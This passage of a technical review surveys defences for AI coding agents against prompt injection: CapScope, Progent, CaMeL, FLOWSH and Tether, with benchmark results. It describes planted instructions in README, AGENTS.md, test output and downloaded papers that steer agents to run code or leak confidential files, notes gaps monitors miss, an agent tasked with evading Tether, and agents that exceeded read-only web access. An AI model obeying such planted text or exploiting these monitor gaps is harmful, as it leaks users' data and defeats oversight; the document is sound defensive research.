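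A single policy for the whole task could not separate the two. If the runner needs the rights *N*<sub>run</sub> and the patcher needs *N*<sub>patch</sub>, a policy *G* that they share has to satisfy

*N*<sub>run</sub> ∪ *N*<sub>patch</sub> ⊆ *G*

so the runner gets the patcher's write access. A sandbox has this difficulty with different tasks, and here it appears inside one task.

### What happened in 300 runs

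Bouras and colleagues built CapScope on Pi, an open-source coding agent, and tested it on five small Python projects. Each project had one bug, such as an off-by-one error in a date range or a discount applied in the wrong case, and tests that failed because of it. The attack text asked the agent to run a program from the project or write to one of the project's files. Either action could be reasonable in another maintenance job, but the repair required neither. The researchers put the text in five places: the README, the `AGENTS.md` instruction file, a skill file, a source comment and the test output.

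The experiment compared four conditions. In the first, every agent had ambient authority. In the second, all the agents shared a fixed list of forbidden actions, such as opening password files. In the third, they shared a stricter policy that a model had written for the task before anyone read the attack text. The fourth was CapScope. All four conditions used the same orchestrator, runner, patcher and verifier (which reran the tests), and the same model, Alibaba's qwen3.5-flash. Three trials of each combination made 4 × 5 × 5 × 3 = 300 runs.

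| Condition | Attack took effect | Repair completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient authority | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One shared policy for the task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The fixed list was nearly useless because the attacks used ordinary project actions that weren't on it. Fitting the policy to the task helped a little. Results improved much more when CapScope also gave each agent its own share of the rights.

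The model was no harder to fool under CapScope. It still proposed the attacker's action in 34 of 75 runs, but the harness allowed the action in only three. This is good evidence for the design, because the protection didn't depend on a small model recognizing the attack. A stronger model would probably have been fooled less often under every condition.

All three successful attacks came through `AGENTS.md`. Bouras and colleagues describe two ways an attack could still succeed, both involving an action that the ceiling already allowed. Sometimes a sub-agent had a wider grant than its job needed, such as a whole folder instead of one file. In other cases, the planted text influenced how the orchestrator described a subtask, so the sub-agent received the capability the attacker wanted.

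Real attackers would put their text where it works best, so the result for `AGENTS.md` alone matters more than the average. CapScope let through 3 of the 15 attacks placed there, compared with 11 of 15 under the shared task policy, but that is still too many if an attacker can keep trying.

Of the seven unfinished repairs, two failed because the first prediction left out permission to write the source file that contained the bug. In two others, the runner worked out the correct edit, but the edit never reached the patcher, which could have made it. The last three passed their tests but ran out of time, so they counted as failures.

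Runs with CapScope took, on average, more than twice as long as runs with ambient authority. Five runs that hit the 15-minute limit raised the CapScope mean; the median was lower, at 208 seconds. After a refusal, the model often tried the attacker's action again. A developer at the keyboard could stop these retries, but no human took part in the experiment.

CapScope was tested on only five small repairs with one model, so the results don't show how well it would work for a large redesign or a change of libraries. The gain also depends on splitting the work between agents. If one agent both reads the test output and edits the source, it needs both sets of rights, and CapScope would presumably do little better than the shared task policy.

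### Handing rights from one agent to another

A common rule in this research is now that a sub-agent gets no more rights than its parent could grant. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) gives a short proof that the rule holds over any number of handovers, since a subset of a subset is still a subset. If every grant narrows the one before, and the harness checks each of them, no agent in the chain can do anything that the original grant excluded.

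Rights can also narrow in ways that CapScope doesn't record. In *DelegateGuard* (2026), a grant includes the purpose of the work, the kinds of data involved, the permitted destinations and the number of further handovers. An orchestrator that is allowed to summarise a confidential contract can start an agent to format the summary and return it to the user. If the orchestrator tries to add an outside web address as a destination, the system rejects the grant before the formatting agent starts.

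A store inside one harness is no longer enough when the agents run on different machines, so *AGENTCAP* (2026) uses signed tokens. The receiving side checks every signature in the chain and whether any grant has been withdrawn. It never relies on an earlier check, which addresses Saltzer and Schroeder's worry about remembered permissions.

Actual products narrow rights much less. *AuthorityLens* (2026) examined OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, and found that a sub-agent started from its main "Build" setting lost the to-do list and the ability to start further agents, but could still edit files and run shell commands. These restrictions keep the workflow tidy, but a prompt injection in the sub-agent could still do nearly everything that one in the main agent could. Another kind of OpenCode agent could read `.env` without asking for permission, although Build had to ask. If a main agent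 can start a sub-agent like that, it gains a right by delegating.

### What a valid permission still lets through

CapScope doesn't keep data secret, because an agent that may read one file and write another can copy the contents across. Its limits on reading also apply only to the file-reading tool. By default, the command check allows `grep`, `find` and `ls`, which can look outside the folder that the agent may read. The runner in the example could therefore search the source code, or files elsewhere on the disk, unless a sandbox stopped it.

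CapScope also does not prevent an agent from misusing rights it needs for its job. The patcher has to edit source files, so if a planted comment leads it to weaken a password check, CapScope allows the edit.

Permitted commands are the largest gap, even in the example of the signing key. The tampered test file is a program, so its author could have made it change the key directly, without persuading a model. CapScope would have detected only an ordinary test run. A sandbox that made `src` read-only for the runner's processes would stop this, and the runner's capabilities already specify what the sandbox should allow. Combining CapScope with a sandbox looks more promising than using either alone, though the 300 runs didn't test the combination.

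### When the first prediction is wrong

If the prediction is too narrow, the harness refuses a step that the repair needs. CapScope can then ask the user to approve one more capability. This brings back confirmation prompts, but they are rarer and more specific. Bouras and colleagues switched this option off, so we don't know how often users would be asked or how well they would answer. Only two of the 75 repairs failed for lack of a permission, but such failures could be much more common in a large project.

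Predicted rights that are too broad can easily go unnoticed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that enforcing a policy correctly doesn't show that it is the right policy, and treats checking that a policy is right as an open research problem. *Aletheia* (2026) addresses part of this problem. Repository instruction files can lead an agent to request permissions, and Aletheia uses the project's own tests to check whether the task needs them.

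Christodorescu and colleagues point out that when the user makes a follow-up request, the harness could clear the conversation and predict the rights again. This is secure, but the agent loses what it has learned. CapScope makes much the same choice by setting a new ceiling on rights for each session.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) suggests charging an agent units for each right instead of setting a fixed limit. In its worked example, reading a repository's code uses 1.5 units a minute and permission to write as well uses 12, so the agent has a reason to read first and ask for more only when necessary. Later, a planted instruction tells the agent to collect the owner's private code while it is summarising public bug reports. The agent has enough units for eight private repositories but not a ninth, and the owner then sees a single request for 22 more. That request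 looks very odd for a summary and is easier to judge than 22 separate prompts, but by then the agent has already had access to eight repositories.

### Progent: let the rights change, but control the growth

For some tasks, the tools needed can't be predicted. A user might ask an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice, and nobody knows which tools that requires until the agent has read the email. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can change the agent's rights partway through a task.

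A Progent policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid a tool, with conditions on its arguments. One rule might allow Slack messages only to Alice. The harness blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the work goes on. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, Progent accepts a new policy *P*′ automatically only when

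*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

A solver, a program that settles questions of logic, checks whether a proposed change only narrows the agent's rights. Any other change needs approval, either from a person or through a setting. Even if the model proposing a change has read an attacker's text, it can't pass off an expansion of rights as a narrowing.

The main test was AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks involving email, Slack, banking and travel. Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% with GPT-4o, even though the researchers automatically approved every expansion of the agent's rights. With the initial policy frozen, the rate was 2.5%, so most of the benefit came from rights set before the agent read anything. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%.

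Only 6% of the policy changes on AgentDojo needed approval, and no attack succeeded when a person reviewed those changes and the initial policy. An ordinary user in a hurry would probably do worse. Shi and colleagues also connected Progent to OpenHands, a coding agent, but gave it the same office tasks, so their results provide little evidence about code repair. With a shell tool, the argument that Progent checks is the text of a command, so its policies have the same problems as command rules.

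### CaMeL: write the plan before seeing the data

Google DeepMind's CaMeL fixes the agent's whole plan in advance, as well as its rights. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) gives the example of a request to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder. One model sees only this request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and extracts the address. A special interpreter runs the program and tags the address as coming from an email. Before sending anything, it checks whether the user's rules allow a message to an address from that source. If they don't, it can ask the user. CaMeL calls these tags "capabilities", but they describe data and don't grant permission to act.

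An attacker who controls the email can therefore supply a false address, but can't add a step to the plan. However, the agent can no longer finish some tasks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives CaMeL's completion rate on AgentDojo as 67%. In *SecureClaw*, Ma and Schmid (2026) ran adapted versions of CaMeL and Progent on the same AgentDojo tasks to compare them with a system of their own. CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while Progent let 24 attacks through and completed 59. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), CaMeL again let through the smallest share of attacks, 2.5%, and completed 27.5% of tasks. PromptArmor, a simpler defence, let through 7.5% and completed 90%.

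CaMeL lowers task success less with stronger models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that it lowered success on industrial maintenance tasks by an average of 21.6 points across five models, but by 13.4 for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures happened because the plan had no branch for something the agent learned only from a tool's result.

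Debugging is hard to plan in advance because the next step usually depends on the last error message. Work on a computer screen has a similar difficulty, and Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) measured how much planning it takes in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. Their plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches for AgentDojo. The agent kept at most 57% of the performance of the best ordinary agents. An attacker could also use a fake button on the screen to steer it into a harmful branch already in the plan.

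Coding agents must often follow instructions they find in a file, and a fixed plan handles such tasks badly. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes an AgentDojo task to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With the policy checks off, CaMeL wrote a plan that accepted an instruction for each of its tools, so whoever wrote the file could choose the actions. Turning the checks on blocked every attack, but far fewer tasks succeeded.

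Peters-Gill and colleagues found a further weakness when several agents work together. An orchestrator may put text from a database into its request to another agent. That agent treats the request as coming from its user, so the attacker's text now counts as trusted. CapScope's orchestrator can make the same mistake when `AGENTS.md` influences a subtask, although the ceiling limits the damage. Their remedy is to send instructions and data separately, so that the planning model in the second agent never sees the data. On a version of AgentDojo for several agents, this reduced successful attacks from 0.2% to none. (Without CaMeL the average was 12.9%, but GPT-5.5 resisted every attack unaided.)

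None of these tests of CaMeL involved repairing code. Its interpreter can track an address through the variables of the short program it runs, but a run of pytest is a single step in that program. The interpreter records the command and the printed result, but not which files the tests read or changed.

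## Can a shell keep track of where its data came from?

FLOWSH, the shell that Kim and colleagues built, records which files each command reads or changes, which CaMeL doesn't do. FLOWSH uses information-flow control, which labels data by source and permitted readers and checks the labels before an action takes effect. The computer scientist Dorothy Denning published the technique's mathematical basis in 1976.

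Sandboxes and CapScope determine which files and servers an agent can use, but whether some actions are safe depends on what the agent has already read. Fetching a public web page is harmless until the agent has read a secret document that the request could leak. A fixed list of permitted sites either allows the request both before and after the agent reads the document or blocks it both times.

### How labels combine

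Each piece of data has an integrity label, which records whether its source is trusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists the people who may read it. Anything made from several inputs needs a label of its own. Suppose A, B and C may read a design note, while B, C and D may read a budget. A summary could contain facts from either, so only people who may read both should get it:

{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

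For trust, a single untrusted input makes the result untrusted. If a label is a pair of a trust level *i* and a set of readers *Q*, the combination of two labels, called their join, is

(*i*<sub>1</sub>, *Q*<sub>1</sub>) ⊔ (*i*<sub>2</sub>, *Q*<sub>2</sub>) = (the lower of *i*<sub>1</sub> and *i*<sub>2</sub>, *Q*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *Q*<sub>2</sub>)

It is hard to tell which parts of its input a model used for a given sentence. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, therefore label the model's output with the join of all the labels in its input. Their system, FIDES, can check two policies before a tool call. The integrity policy allows a consequential action only if everything that influenced it is trusted, and the confidentiality policy allows data to be sent only if every recipient is a permitted reader.

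The second policy is useful even when nobody is attacking. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered email. Priya has emailed Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has also emailed Alex. Once the agent has read both emails, the permitted readers of anything it writes are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so a reply to Marco needs approval. If Priya had copied Marco in, the agent could send the reply without approval.

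A system can require both policies or accept either one. For network requests, FLOWSH as tested accepts either, so an agent that has read only trusted data may send confidential data anywhere. The reasoning is that no attacker can have influenced the decision. This suits developers, who upload private code to servers every day, but it also allows the model's own mistakes, such as uploading the wrong file to a public site. Kim and colleagues note that users can require the reader check every time, though this means more approvals.

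### What FLOWSH does with a command

The harness passes FLOWSH the command and the label of everything the model has read so far. FLOWSH starts the command in a bubblewrap sandbox, where the command can exchange data with the outside only through files and a network proxy. FLOWSH monitors both.

While the command runs, a monitor in the Linux kernel records every file that the command, or any program it starts, opens for reading. The proxy records every server it contacts. FLOWSH joins these labels as they come in, so the label of a command *c* that opens files *f*<sub>1</sub> to *f*<sub>*m*</sub> and contacts servers *e*<sub>1</sub> to *e*<sub>*n*</sub> ends up as

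ℓ(*c*) = ℓ(agent) ⊔ ℓ(*f*<sub>1</sub>) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(*f*<sub>*m*</sub>) ⊔ ℓ(*e*<sub>1</sub>) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(*e*<sub>*n*</sub>)

FLOWSH can compute this without analyzing the program. The monitor identifies each file by its internal number in the file system, so it recognizes the file even when a command opens it through a link. If records accumulate too fast, FLOWSH pauses the command. If a record is still lost, FLOWSH treats the command as if it may have read anything.

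FLOWSH puts a command's file changes in a temporary layer, where the command can read them but other programs can't yet. When the command ends, FLOWSH compares the command's final label with the strictest label that each changed file accepts. If every change passes, FLOWSH applies them all. Otherwise, the user approves or refuses the whole set, because applying only some of the changes could leave files inconsistent. For example, a command might rename a file and update a protected settings file to match. If only the rename were applied, the settings would still refer to the old name.

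FLOWSH can't hold a network request in a layer like this, because nobody can take data back once a server has received it. The proxy therefore checks each request before it leaves, using the label the command has built up by then. If the policy forbids the request, the command gets an error and keeps running. Afterwards the agent learns which server FLOWSH blocked and can ask the user to allow a second attempt. The proxy applies the same check to requests that only fetch a page. Kim and colleagues mention OpenAI agents that were allowed only to read the web but still wrote to a public wiki and exchanged messages there.

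Finally, FLOWSH labels the command's output and every file the command changed. It stores each file's label in the file system with the file, so a scratch copy of a secret document still has the document's label when the agent opens it in a later session.

### A research task with a planted instruction

In Kim and colleagues' main example, a user asks an agent to find published work on a topic and compare it with the user's project, whose design document is confidential. One of the papers the agent downloads contains an instruction to install a comparison tool and run it on that document. The tool belongs to an attacker and sends the document to their server.

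| Defence | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation of each command | The user sees a series of commands, but not their effects, and approves them all | The document leaks |
| Loose sandbox | Every command runs | The document leaks |
| Strict sandbox | The agent can't reach untrusted sites or confidential files | No leak, but no comparison either |
| FLOWSH | Searching, downloading and reading run without a prompt; installing and running the tool needs approval | The user can refuse the attack and keep the comparison |

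The first row assumes that the user says yes every time. That is plausible given approval fatigue, but Kim and colleagues didn't measure it for this task.

The labels explain the last row. Once the agent reads the paper, its context is untrusted. Once it also reads the design document, its context is restricted to that document's readers as well. The agent can still search and compare, because the results stay in the project folder. Installing the tool would change a protected folder in the user's home, which an agent with an untrusted context may not do. Running the tool would send data to somebody who isn't a permitted reader. The request to install and run it therefore violates both policies. The prompt can show the protected folder and the possible leak, which a line of shell code would not reveal.

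### How many approvals it saves

Kim and colleagues tested FLOWSH with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 "knowledge tasks" of their own, such as triaging bug reports or planning a week from chat messages, and on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench. They ran each task three times. They compared FLOWSH with simple information-flow control, which marks all shell output as untrusted and secret, and with three sandboxes. The loose sandbox allows everything, the standard one follows Claude Code's settings, and the strict one blocks all writing and nearly all network access.

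In the first setting, a simulated ideal reviewer refused every call that the planted text had influenced and approved the rest.

| Defence | Knowledge tasks completed | Approvals per completed task | Terminal-Bench completed | Approvals per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose sandbox | 96.1% | 6.7 | 77.5% | 9.7 |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 64.4% | 10.0 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 1.9% | 0 |
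| Simple flow control | 60.8% | 1.8 | 67.8% | 9.4 |
| FLOWSH | 88.2% | 1.2 | 67.8% | 0.4 |

FLOWSH needed fewer approvals per completed task than the loose sandbox, by a factor of 5.8 on the knowledge tasks and 22.5 on Terminal-Bench. Its completion rate was lower by 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points, respectively.

That baseline favors FLOWSH. A loose sandbox can't guarantee that any command is safe, so the researchers counted an approval before every shell command, even one that only read a file. Claude Code and VS Code prompt for approval less often, so a developer switching from either would notice a smaller drop in approvals. The researchers also marked Terminal-Bench's task files as trusted and public, which left FLOWSH little to protect.

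FLOWSH and simple flow control completed the same share of Terminal-Bench, but simple flow control needed 9.4 approvals per completed task, while FLOWSH needed 0.4. The difference must come from watching what each command actually reads and changes.

When an attack reached the model, FLOWSH's first request for approval was about the attack in 39 of 45 runs. A real reviewer would make mistakes that the ideal reviewer didn't. Nobody has yet tested whether people decide better when an approval prompt describes effects and data flows.

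### What happens when nobody can approve

In the second setting, FLOWSH and simple flow control blocked whatever would have needed approval, while each sandbox allowed everything within its limits. The researchers also ran 19 attack cases, three times each. They made the attacker stronger than in real life by giving it control of everything the model wrote once the planted text reached the model. The attack counts below leave out runs in which the text never reached the model.

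| Defence | Successful attacks | Knowledge tasks completed | Terminal-Bench completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose sandbox | 51 of 51 | 94.1% | 77.9% |
| Standard sandbox | 3 of 39 | 76.5% | 64.8% |
| Strict sandbox | 0 of 39 | 47.1% | 2.2% |
| Simple flow control | 0 of 32 | 35.3% | 21.3% |
| FLOWSH | 0 of 40 | 58.8% | 61.8% |

FLOWSH let the agent complete more work than the other two defences that stopped every attack. The standard sandbox let it complete even more, but failed three times, each time against the same attack. A team that runs agents overnight might reasonably prefer the standard sandbox if the laptop holds nothing very secret.

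On knowledge tasks, the agent using FLOWSH failed only when a task needed both untrusted and confidential data. Of the 51 runs, 27 needed both, and the agent completed 21 of those with a reviewer but only 6 without one. It completed the other 24 in both settings without any approvals.

Shell commands also ran more slowly under FLOWSH, taking between 0.4 and 1 second, compared with less than 0.1 second in the loose sandbox. Whole tasks took 17% to 34% longer and used 17% to 55% more tokens. Some of this overhead may be avoidable. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a label tracker that also runs in the Linux kernel and slows agent work by 1.9%, though it blocks forbidden operations directly instead of holding a command's changes back.

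A similar monitor from another company supports the general approach. In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded sessions of coding agents through a system that runs each command on a disposable copy of the files. The system blocked all 344 harmful sessions and wrongly interrupted 4.7% of 1,590 harmless ones. On the same sessions, Claude Code's approving model caught 91.6% of the harmful ones and interrupted 9.7% of the harmless ones. The comparison slightly favored Tether, because the researchers kept only sessions it could follow and had refined its policy on recordings from the benchmarks.

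### Who assigns the first labels?

All of this depends on the data's initial labels. For the knowledge tasks, Kim and colleagues set them by hand, including which coworkers could read which folder. As a strict but safe default, a file without a stored label counted as untrusted and readable only by the user.

Microsoft makes the opposite choice in its kit for building agents, which includes FIDES as an experimental feature. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) warns that a tool counts as trusted and public if its author forgot to label it. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, such a tool would count as untrusted and private, and Microsoft is asking developers whether to switch to that default.

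A wrong label creates a vulnerability that the checks can't detect. FLOWSH's test settings mark package repositories as trusted, presumably because installing any library would otherwise taint the session. But anyone can publish a package on the big public repositories. If an agent that has read nothing untrusted installs a malicious package, the package's code runs in a trusted context and, under those settings, could send confidential files anywhere.

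*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys research in which developers or administrators usually assign the labels when they set up a system. Asking end users to do it assumes that they can say which tools and agents deserve trust, which the paper calls a strong assumption.

The service that holds the data can often track its origin better than a shell can. GitHub's MCP server can now label files from public repositories as untrusted and public, and files from private ones as trusted and private. Copilot's command-line program has experimental support for these labels. Labels from an unknown supplier's server are only as reliable as the supplier, and *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that companies may have to certify them or stick to vendors they trust. Software can also guess where data came from. *The Granularity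 Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) reports an automatic method that did this correctly 77.4% of the time on 20 real MCP tools. It chooses the stricter label when in doubt, so many of its errors should reduce convenience rather than safety.

Enforcing rules also requires knowledge of the particular project. Zheng and colleagues studied the instruction files of 64 popular projects and found 1,127 rules that a computer could in principle check. Only 26.4% of these specified the files or commands they applied to. A monitor can't enforce a rule such as "never modify upstream source code" until somebody lists the folders that contain that code.

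### Labels that only get stricter

Joining labels can remove permitted readers and trust but never restore them, so the longer an agent works, the less it is allowed to do. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) study this effect, known as label creep, in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*.

The date repair might take place in a company project whose files are trusted but open only to staff. The agent runs the tests and fetches a page about date formats. FLOWSH allows the fetch because the context is still trusted. The page is untrusted, so the context becomes both untrusted and restricted to staff, and every later request to an outside site needs approval. A public project wouldn't need these approvals, because anyone may read its files.

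FLOWSH's cautious assumptions make label creep worse. It treats opening a file as reading all of it. Because it doesn't track the order of reads and writes, a file that a command writes before it reads a secret gets the secret's label too. It also gives every response from GitHub the same label, whoever wrote it. Tether has a similar problem with searches. Of its 74 false alarms, 17 came from commands that opened secret or sensitive files, such as a search through the whole disk.

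Gregory and colleagues simulated teams of agents, without any language model, to see how far better organisation would help. The share of tool calls made under a restrictive label fell when they used more agents, let agents pass results directly to each other, or gave all the sensitive tools to a few of them. Sending everything through a central orchestrator, as many products do, added about five percentage points in one test, because the orchestrator picks up labels from every agent. Even with the best arrangement, many calls were still made under restrictive labels, so they conclude that a system also needs safe ways to remove labels.

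One way is to ask the user to vouch for data. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email containing ten tasks. If the user endorses the email as trusted, the agent can do all ten without asking for ten separate approvals. An agent that knew the policies in advance and could choose between asking for endorsement and asking for individual approvals needed up to 1.9 times fewer interventions than FIDES. But a user who endorses an email without spotting a planted instruction has approved that instruction too. Kolluri and colleagues decided against a similar shortcut for confidential data, because whether to release it depends heavily on the situation.

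FIDES can instead give untrusted text to a second model that has no tools, as CaMeL does. If that model may answer only yes or no, an attacker can influence just one bit, which a policy may allow. This works well for sorting email but helps less with a failing test, because the agent usually has to read the error message itself.

### Linux, background programs and 19 attacks

FLOWSH's prototype runs on Ubuntu 26.04 and relies on Linux features for its monitor, temporary layer and stored labels. A developer on macOS or Windows would need a Linux virtual machine. Git doesn't store the file attributes that hold the labels, so a colleague who downloads the project starts again with the default ones.

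FLOWSH also ends every process when the command that started it ends. Of the 86 Terminal-Bench runs that FLOWSH failed with a reviewer present, 21 needed something to keep running in the background, such as a server. Another 44 were runs of tasks that the loose sandbox never completed either. Web developers keep a local server running for most of the day, so the lack of background processes is a serious gap for them.

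The 19 attack cases covered a narrow range. Eleven tried to overwrite a file that would later run code, and eight tried to send out confidential data. Kim and colleagues wrote both the attacks and the policy that stopped them. Even if the runs were independent, 40 runs without a successful attack would be compatible with a success rate of up to 7.5% by the statistical rule of three, and repeated runs of the same case are not independent. Even a thousand repeats would tell us little, because the check is ordinary code that gives the same answer to the same label. An attacker would look for a route that the monitor misses or a label that is wrong.

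Sistla and colleagues searched for such routes in Tether using an agent told to get past it. The agent succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version, partly because the monitor did not account for hard links, which are second names for the same file. Two rounds of repairs reduced the success rate to zero on the ten tasks they tried. The way FLOWSH identifies files avoids that gap, but a new monitor of this kind probably has others.

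Some harm involves no forbidden flow. In the two collections of sessions that Sistla and colleagues used, 28.2% and 22.1% could be judged only by reading the content, for instance when an agent makes a malicious change to a file it is supposed to edit. FLOWSH has to allow such edits, or an agent that had read a stranger's bug report could never fix the bug. It marks the edited file as untrusted, and later commands that read the file inherit that label, but only if they run inside FLOWSH.
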